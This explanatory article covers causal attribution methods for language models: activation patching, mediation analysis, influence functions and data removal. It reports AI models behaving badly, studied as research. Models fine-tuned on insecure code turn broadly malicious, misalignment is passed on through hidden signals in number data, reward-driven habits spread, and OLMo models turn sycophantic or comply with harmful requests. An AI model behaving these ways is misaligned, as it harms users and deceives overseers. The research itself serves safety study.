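In one of these tasks, the model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed some milk to someone, and it must name that person. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the *circuit* for this task, the set of parts that carries it out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair had new names, none of which appeared twice. The outcome was how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, on a logarithmic scale.

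The head L9H9 copies the right name to the end of the sentence. Its effects were:

| Effect of L9H9 | Change in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Denoising | 2.575 |
| Interaction | −2.281 |
| Noising | 0.294 |

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads under denoising but twelfth under noising. Restoring its original output in a corrupted run has a very large effect, while corrupting that output in an intact run has almost none. The two prompt lines that were each enough to cause the harm showed the same pattern.

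Denoising, in turn, misses components that noising finds. Nine heads detect that a name has appeared before and pass this on to other heads, so they have almost no effect unless the rest of the circuit is working. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there. The rankings also depend on the corrupted prompt. If it only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, and four of the nine heads drop out of the top 26 even under noising.

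The sign of a head's interaction doesn't show which other heads it depends on or replaces. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether a negative interaction means that other heads can take over. They corrupted L9H9 and two similar heads together, then measured the heads that seemed to be their backups. Three of the four backups with negative interactions had almost exactly the same effect as before. Another head, whose own interaction was close to zero, became six times as important, going from 0.05 to 0.31.

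Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the circuit alone had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. When the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads raise the preference for the right name, since corrupting only them lowers it by 1.44. When the circuit is corrupted, they lower the preference, since corrupting them as well raises it by 1.08. Whether these heads help the model therefore depends on what the circuit is doing.

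#### How far this extends to larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small, older models. The detailed results for individual heads are all from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the rankings in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The derivation doesn't depend on model size, and the rankings agreed less in the larger GPT-2 models, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in a modern chatbot.

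Researchers often test patching methods on artificial networks compiled from short programs so that they know the right answer. These tests can be misleading because many such networks lack interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found none in 99 of 129.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, also found that the effect of patching two parts of GPT-2 small together often differed from the sum of their separate effects. But testing every pair of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL would take 719,400 runs per prompt, and larger groups are far more numerous. Their method lets each part's setting take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only on or off, so an optimiser can adjust all the settings at once. In a test on GPT-2 medium, it found a set of parts nearly as influential as the one from a greedy search, and was 229 times faster.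 It returns only one influential set, though there may be others.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

The mediation formula cannot be evaluated when the data never contain the required combination of values. But a network returns an output for any activation values patched into it, including ones it would never compute itself.

The problem is easiest to see when an investigator patches only part of a head's or layer's output. Researchers often patch a single *direction*, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in that output, because many of the features that a model uses seem to correspond to directions. Makelov and colleagues warn that this can create an "interpretability illusion". Their toy example computes three hidden values from the input x:

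h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input affects the output only through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch a run with x = 1 using the value from x = 5, along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for x = 5, so the direction appears to carry the input. But the input never affects the output along this direction in an unpatched run, and no input produces those three hidden values.

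Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. An optimiser found a direction in one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that transforms the numbers at each position. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but patching the MLP's entire hidden output did not reduce it. When they removed the portion of the direction that cannot affect later calculations, the reduction fell from 47% to 14%. When they did the same for a direction in the residual stream, its effect barely changed.

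Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger co-wrote both papers.) They note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4% of the time, and regard this as a failure to find anything. They also show that the check can reject a correct explanation. In the toy network, h₃ is plainly responsible for the output, and patching it gives the right answer of 5. But the patch gives only 1.8 once the investigator removes the part of that direction that cannot affect the output. Wu and colleagues consider unused routes interesting facts about a network that a good method ought to find.

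The reply is right about the check, and a patch that changes 4% of answers is a poor example of a successful patch. Still, the toy network shows why this matters for attribution. An unused route may reveal what a network could do, but it cannot explain an answer that the network gave without using it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, find that unnatural states are common. Suppose that the natural values of two numbers fill a circle. Combining the first number from one point with the second from another can give a point outside the circle, up to 1.4 times the radius from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Grant and colleagues tried three popular methods on language models, and all three shifted the internal values away from their natural range.

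Some of these shifts are harmless because the later layers ignore them, but in a second toy network the shift affected the output. Grant and colleagues added the average difference between classes A and B to inputs of class B, which made the network classify them as A. For one of the two kinds of input, the change happened entirely through a unit that is inactive for every natural input. When they moved the patched values back into the natural range of class A, the network no longer changed its answer. In an extended version, the same patch produced class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so an investigator who tested only the first contexts would have missed the side effect.

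As a partial remedy, they add a penalty on patched values that stray from natural ones when they search for directions. On artificial data, this reduced the average divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the patches less accurate. They have no general way to tell a harmful shift from a harmless one.

How much it matters that patched values are unnatural depends on what the patch is for. A developer who plans to release the patched model will be releasing it with those values, so the main concern is side effects in untested contexts. An investigator who wants to explain a harmful reply from the original model needs patched values that the model could have computed itself.

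### Looking for the layers behind harmful text

Few studies have applied mediation analysis to harmful output, and the ones that exist are weak evidence about its causes. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, patched six versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran the harmful prompt, replaced one part's values with those from the harmless prompt, and measured

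effect of M = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(patched) − P(harmless)|

Each P is the model's set of probabilities for the next word, and the bars stand for the total difference between two sets. A positive effect means the patch moved the model's probabilities closer to those it gives on the harmless prompt.

The effects were positive in the late layers, near zero in the middle and negative in the last layer. In the largest instruction-trained Qwen model, patching a late MLP had an effect of about 0.15, while patching most attention blocks had almost none. In one Llama model, the effect of patching late MLPs reached only about 0.01. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful content arises in the late MLPs and that a small set of neurons in the final layer acts as a gate. Patching small blocks of neurons had no statistically significant effect. They take this as a sign that few neurons are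 involved, but it could just as well mean that many neurons each contribute a little.

More seriously, this outcome does not measure harm. If a model refuses to explain bombs but explains books, a patch that moves it towards the book prompt moves it away from refusing. The measure also goes up if the patch changes the subject. In the bomb and book example, the most likely next word changed from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word is a refusal or an instruction.

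The paper's description of the patch also seems inconsistent with its results. If the patch replaced every hidden state in a layer, as the paper states, later layers would receive nothing from the harmful prompt. The output would then match the harmless run, and the effect would be large and positive at every layer. The reported effects don't follow this pattern, so the patch was probably narrower than described, or the words of the two prompts did not line up.

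Ganguli and Moraffah also tried a defence that pushes the values in three late layers towards the harmless prompts, which gave an improvement of about 4% as scored by a judge model. This result does concern harmful replies, and it suggests that changing the late layers can slightly reduce harm, but it does not show that those layers caused the harm.

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) argues that a part of a network may appear responsible for toxic replies only because it is active in conversations about politics, where toxic replies are more common. The researchers had two small models complete prompts from a standard collection, and 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic. They then sorted the prompts into three topics and reweighted the data so that topic no longer predicted the prompt. After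 this adjustment, responsibility was spread more evenly over the models' MLPs, especially in Bloomz.

Fotouhi and colleagues did no patching, so their result depends on the same kind of assumptions as the mediation formula, including overlap. Overlap is doubtful here because the prompt completely determines the internal values. They reduced each set of values to 25 numbers to lessen this problem. They left it to future work to test whether switching off the parts they identified reduces toxicity. The study is a useful warning about earlier claims that a few neurons cause toxicity, but it does not show that any part can change toxicity, let alone that one caused it. An investigator who patches between two prompts on the same topic can avoid the overlap problem without reweighting.

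### Features behind broadly misaligned answers

The best evidence about an internal cause of harmful behaviour comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. If developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it may start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

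To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to 10:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
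2. They *steered* the original GPT-4o with each of these by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's values at every position in the text.
3. They kept the 10 features that produced the most misaligned answers while at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models give fewer of them. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

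These experiments show that the features can change the behaviour in both directions. Joshi and colleagues argue about refusal that such a result supports a claim about what an intervention does under the tested conditions, but does not show that the investigator has found *the* mechanism. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature became more active in the misaligned models, and that its increase separated them perfectly from the aligned ones. The toy examples of unused routes lack this further evidence.

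Even so, the steering does not show how much of the misalignment the feature caused. Its strength was chosen to have a large effect, and may be far greater than the increase that fine-tuning produced. To measure the feature's contribution, an investigator would treat fine-tuning as the treatment and the feature as the mediator, and run four arms:

| | Feature at its original level | Feature at its fine-tuned level |
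|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Original model | Does the natural increase cause misalignment? |
| Fine-tuned weights | Does restoring the feature remove it? | Misaligned model |

The program would record the feature's value at each position in one model and copy it into the other as both process the same text. If restoring the original level removed most of the malicious answers, the feature would have been necessary for them. If raising it by the natural amount produced them, it would have been sufficient. Steering doesn't fill in either missing cell, because it adds or subtracts a fixed amount instead of copying the other model's level.

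The toxic persona feature seems to be only part of the explanation. In models trained on data with 5% bad examples, it was already more active, although the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests. The feature is therefore a promising early warning, but some increase in its activity is not enough to produce misaligned answers. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any fine-tuned model. The directions of the 10 features also overlap more than those of random features, so adding one may partly add the others.

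OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several are related to a helpful assistant persona, and steering showed that they promote aligned answers. The misalignment might therefore come from a stronger toxic persona, a weaker assistant persona, or an interaction between them. Restoring each persona to its original strength, first separately and then together, would distinguish these possibilities.

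Later work makes it less likely that the toxic persona is peculiar to GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four open-weight models. Features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm became more active, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models' rate of such answers almost back to its original level. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same direction.

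A developer who only wants to stop the malicious answers may not need the four arms. If subtracting the feature works and causes no serious side effects, they can release the model with that change. But they need the missing arms before they can say that the toxic persona drove the misalignment. Even then, the feature would be a mediator, and they would still have to find out which part of the training strengthened it.

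## Training data and rewards: retraining, approximations and removable parts

A developer can test whether part of the training strengthened a feature such as the toxic persona by retraining the model without that part. Each data source or reward signal is then a component. The developer could release the retrained model, unlike a patched network.

The main obstacle to retraining is its price. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 H100 hours to pretrain each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining*. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses for its estimates, pretraining one model costs about $50,000. Testing every combination of ten data sources would cost about $51 million, even for models well behind the frontier.

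### One retraining is one draw

Training is partly random, because the program shuffles the examples and often starts from random weights. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different models. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small model a nonsense habit in three runs with identical settings, and the habit appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

If f(S, ξ) is the behaviour of a model trained on data S with random seed ξ, then

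f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

where F(S) is the average over seeds and ε is the luck of one run. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large the second term is. They trained models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the data. The ratio for a typical test item was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2 small. With one run per dataset, luck would account for 77% of the variation in the image classifier and 28% in GPT-2. Leaving out one small data source usually changes F much less than swapping half the data, while the luck stays about the same.

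Suppose the rate of harmful replies varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 per 1,000, and leaving out a data source lowers the average rate by 6 per 1,000 (the figures are invented). With one run per arm, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 per 1,000, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With five runs per arm, the standard error falls to 1.9 and the effect is clear. Checking more replies from the same two models would not reduce the standard error, because the error comes from variation between runs. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data which looks unimportant in one run may matter in the next.

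Even the average can miss an important effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that some examples drastically change the spread of results across training runs without changing the average. For instance, half the runs with a certain data source might produce 20 harmful replies per 1,000 and the other half none, while every run without it produces 10. This matters to a company that releases only one of the runs with that source, because it could release one that produces 20.

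An investigator may instead care about the model the company released. *MAGIC* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which the seed stays fixed and only the data changes. This is similar to replaying the random draws behind a single reply. The answer applies to one shuffle of the data, so it may not hold for the company's next model.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the best controlled comparisons come from that stage. Betley and colleagues studied emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

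They also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained insecure code, but the user asked for it for teaching purposes. Neither produced the broad misalignment, as both *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, report. The datasets fill three of four arms:

| | Ordinary request | Request for teaching |
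|---|---|---|
| Secure code | No broad misalignment | Not among the controls |
| Insecure code | Broad misalignment | No broad misalignment |

The insecure code was necessary for the misalignment but not sufficient. If the missing arm, secure code with teaching requests, would also show no misalignment, which seems likely, the whole effect is an interaction between the code and the request. The usual interpretation is that the model learns from the apparent intent of an assistant that secretly adds flaws to someone's software. This fits the results well, but the teaching requests also add words to the examples. Another dataset could give a different innocent reason, such as testing a security scanner, to check whether the innocent reason prevents the misalignment or the mention of teaching does.

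A filter that looked only at the code could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one. Sometimes a reader would find nothing suspicious in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. The relevant component is the source of the numbers, since no single sequence looks harmful.

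### More or less text about misaligned AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They pretrained four models on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments) each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a difficult situation. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in the third model's documents and the aligned action in the fourth's.

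The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them:

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

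The filter is a poor way to isolate text about misaligned AI, because it also removed neutral discussion of AI and replaced what it removed with repeats of other documents. Comparing the two synthetic datasets is cleaner, since they are about the same size and cover the same situations. The difference between them is 42 percentage points in those situations and 34 in others, but nearly all of it comes from the text about aligned AI. Extra text about misaligned AI added only 6 points in the situations it covered and nothing in others.

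Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per arm, and their error bars show variation across prompt wordings, not across training runs. Chance differences between runs are very unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points, but they might explain one of 6.

All four models then received the same post-training. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with extra aligned text chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with extra misaligned text also did better than the ordinary one. A developer who tested the models before post-training would have got the direction of that effect wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

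The experiment also suggests a design that needs less compute. Without the system prompt, adding aligned text throughout pretraining led to 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training, while adding it in a final billion tokens led to 15.2%. A developer can start many such short runs from one saved model and repeat each arm with several seeds. These runs can test the effect of adding data, but they cannot remove the influence of text the saved model has already learned from.

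### OpenAI's goblins

Companies rarely publish investigations of their own rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception, and examines a mostly harmless habit. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That makes mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others:

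(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Users chose the personality rather than being assigned it at random, so part of the gap could come from differences between users. For example, people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask about fantasy games more often. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the training behind the personality.

OpenAI next audited the rewards by comparing reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the tasks were the same, the topic can't explain the difference. The creature responses were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than goblins themselves. OpenAI could test this by changing only the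 word "goblin" in a response and scoring it again. The reward would have encouraged the model to mention these creatures in either case.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one condition to the other, and describes a loop that could spread it further:

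reward → responses with goblins → fine-tuning data → a model that writes more goblins

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The parallel rise is weaker evidence than the audit, since another part of the training could have made the model more playful under every prompt. An otherwise identical run without the Nerdy reward would show whether the reward caused the rise, but OpenAI does not report one.

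#### Which part of the fix worked?

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentioning creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

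The fix therefore had four components: the personality, the reward, the data filter and the new instruction. OpenAI's account gives the best evidence about the personality. If former Nerdy users started getting ordinary responses, retiring it should have reduced mentions of goblins by about two-thirds. The mentions returned in GPT-5.5, which shows that the personality's prompt was not necessary for the habit.

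The effects of removing the reward and filtering the data are harder to separate, because OpenAI made both changes for later training. If the loop works as described, removing only the reward would leave goblins in the reused data, and filtering only the data would let the reward bring them back. Testing this would take four training runs: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. A company that only wants to get rid of goblins can reasonably make both changes without running the test.

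The loop also makes "without the reward" ambiguous. An investigator could keep the later fine-tuning data as it was, or let it change as it would have if the reward had never existed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for single examples. When a model's behaviour shapes its future training data, removing one example changes the data that comes after it. Methods that assume a fixed dataset leave out this change.

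### Sycophancy and the choice of teachers

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a more serious case, with less evidence about its components. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal could therefore have done harm in two ways, by rewarding agreement and by weakening the primary signal.

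Suppose the total reward is a weighted average in which the primary signal has a weight of 0.5 (the figures are invented). Adding user feedback with a weight of 0.2, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, reduces the primary signal's weight to 0.4. A developer could separate the effect of adding feedback from the effect of weakening the primary signal by training two more models, one with feedback but the primary weight kept at 0.5, and one without feedback but with the primary weight at 0.4. In both cases, the developer would have to adjust the weights of the other signals so that all the weights still add up to 1.

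OpenAI also saw cases in which users' saved memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers can test the memories' effect without retraining by running the same model with and without them.

The component responsible for a harmful behaviour can be surprising. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions, abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

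Nearly half the pairs used a large model, Qwen3-32B, for every preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, for every rejected response. Another half, roughly, came from many models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Blank and colleagues trained on each part separately:

| | Without the judged pairs | With the judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Qwen pairs | 12% | Between 12% and 22% |
| With the Qwen pairs | 35% | 32% |

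The Qwen pairs alone more than account for the increase. The interaction is negative, between −3 and −13 points, although the full dataset also included a small third part that is not in the table.

When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the tiny model's responses became the preferred ones, sycophancy fell to 0.6%. The large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one, and across many pairs of teachers, the ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well. Yet the training data contained no clear examples of sycophancy. Imitating the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase. The increase came mainly from the contrast between the two teachers, which nobody could find by reading responses one at a time.

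Unlike three other tests of sycophancy on open models, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning established much of the behaviour before preference training, which often had little or no effect. Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy fell slightly during the original preference training of another model, Tülu 3, but more than doubled when they rebuilt the preference pairs with the two Qwen models. Different preference datasets can have opposite effects, which helps reconcile these results and makes "preference training" too broad a component.

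### Estimating the effect of each example

Retraining without each of a million examples is out of the question, so researchers try to estimate what would happen. The classic tool is the *influence function*. Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on training example z for a model with weights θ, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Training tries to minimise the average loss over n examples. If f(θ) measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a harmful reply, then

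change in f from removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The last term, the gradient of the loss, is the direction in which removing z would push the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves, and so how strongly the other examples limit that movement. The first gradient converts the change in weights into a change in behaviour.

The simplest possible model shows where the approximation fails. Let the model be a single number, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 with a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each. The best fit is the mean, 3, and H is 1. Taking f to be θ itself gives:

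| Removed | Influence function | Actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.67 | −2 |

The formula calculates the effect of giving an example slightly less weight, then extrapolates linearly to removing it. Even the exact effects of removing 2 and 6 separately add up to only −1, half the effect of removing both, because each example matters more when fewer others remain. This interaction would remain however accurate the single scores were.

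Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state in *Bergson* that attribution methods generally assume that the effect of removing a group of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. They describe the Shapley value of each example as the exact solution, which would need a training run for every possible subset. But as with the changes to the forum chatbot, these values would not show the effect of removing some of the examples.

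Neural network training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, but the standard derivation of influence functions assumes a single, well-behaved one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions can be derived without this assumption, as a limit of *unrolled differentiation*, which follows a small change in the data through the steps of training. H is also so large for neural networks that every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. For GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries.

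#### How well the estimates predict retraining

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods with 400 actual retrainings of GPT-2 on different subsets of a dataset. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the results, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates this from a few saved stages | 0.39 |
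| EK-FAC | Influence function with an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Luck in the retrainings can lower such scores. If the seed varies, even a perfect prediction of the average F(S) would have a correlation of only

1 / √(1 + λ/R)

with the results, where λ is the ratio that Vary and colleagues measured and R is the number of runs averaged for each subset. For their image classifier, that is 0.48 with one run and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 with five runs it is 0.96, so luck explains little of the low scores there. Averaging over several models helps more: Vary and colleagues got 0.46 from EK-FAC with ten.

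MAGIC's score is impressive, but it is for the narrower question about one model with a fixed seed. MAGIC also requires control of the training run, so someone who has only a model's final weights cannot use it to study the original training.

Newer methods often compare a model's internal values instead of its weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (ICLR 2026) introduces representation gradient tracing, which links a harmful reply to training examples through the internal values and their gradients. The method can pick out individual phrases, and the researchers report good results in tracking harmful content, poisoned data and contaminated knowledge. *Concept Influence* (2026) attributes behaviour to a concept instead of a particular output, and shows that simple probes, which look for a direction in the internal values, approximate this attribution more than ten times faster.

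When an attribution method picks out a known cause, that is some evidence that it works, but it can still mislead. Reddy and colleagues scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A randomly chosen example of insecure code scored higher than one of secure code 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. A harder test would use insecure code requested for teaching, which does not cause broad misalignment. A method that measures causes should give that code a low score.

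In a harsher test, Nautiyal rewarded a model during reinforcement learning for answering "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so he knew which responses had produced the habit. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing those responses and retraining reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing random responses had no effect. The attribution methods found the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but so did a ranking by gradient size, which doesn't take the habit into account. The individual responses that the methods identified as responsible differed from run to run, and even between two sets of responses from the same model.

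### Removing the suspects and training again

The most convincing check is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain and compare the result with random removal. Rosser and Lee, writing on the Alignment Forum, did this with a planted cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones, and had each method choose 6,000 to remove:

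| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Internal values | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

A model that read the examples did best, which is unsurprising when the bad advice is easy to recognise. The method based on internal values removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. Either some risky examples matter much more than others or the difference is partly due to chance.

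Goodfire found a naturally occurring case in OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused requests without one, so the harmful behaviour depended on both the training and the formatting instruction. A probe ranked the 378,000 preference pairs, and in most of the worst-ranked pairs the preferred response complied with the request and the rejected one refused. Removing the worst 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut harmful replies by 78%, and removing all the data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses cut them by 84%. Running the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a judge model.

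Reddy and colleagues removed the most suspicious 20% of the 939,343 examples used to fine-tune Tülu 3. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the examples that a judge model rated least safe barely helped. They trained three seeds per method, so the results are less likely to be due to chance.

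Removing training examples hardly changes some other behaviours. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 ordinary examples and studied seven behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such phrases, yet removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by any method did not make the model use them less. For most of the behaviours, targeted removal was no better than random removal. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Training only on coding problems did not produce refusals, but adding the top-ranked examples back did.

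Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other habits, at least to some extent. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning brings the persona out. Vetter and colleagues looked for earlier sources by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the persona features linked to emergent misalignment. A strong activation is a reason to suspect a document, but only training with and without such documents would show that they contribute to misalignment.

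The sycophancy in OLMo 3 was just as hard to remove. Blank and colleagues filtered out 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method without reducing it. They also found that a random 75,000 of the 125,000 Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. This is overdetermination on a large scale, and additive scores cannot describe it. If removing any random 50,000 pairs changes nothing, every pair must have a score of about zero, and the scores would then wrongly predict that removing all the pairs also changes nothing.

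*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) suggests looking for causes at an intermediate level. It links odd behaviour in commercial and open models, such as GPT-5.1 contradicting a user who states a true fact, to unbalanced chunks of post-training data. A chunk or a teacher model is often a better component than a single example, because a developer can decide to leave it out and is more likely to see an effect from doing so.

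### Training a model in removable parts

A developer can also plan for such questions before training. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, gives each data source its own *expert*, a separate block of the network. The data's owner trains the expert alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model, and a router later decides which experts handle each piece of text. The experts don't have to be trained together, so a developer can remove one, along with the data it was trained on, at any time.

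This makes a factorial experiment practical. A developer could test all 128 combinations of seven experts after training only those experts and the public model. Across 31 tasks, adding experts improved on the public model by a relative average of 41%. But it also makes the model larger, with up to 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time.

Removing an expert leaves exactly the model that would have existed if its owner had never taken part, because no other expert learned from that data. The developer cannot remove the public data or a few bad examples within one owner's dataset in this way. The result may not apply to an ordinary model trained on all the data together. If two sources cause harm only when one network learns from both, separate experts might never produce that harm.

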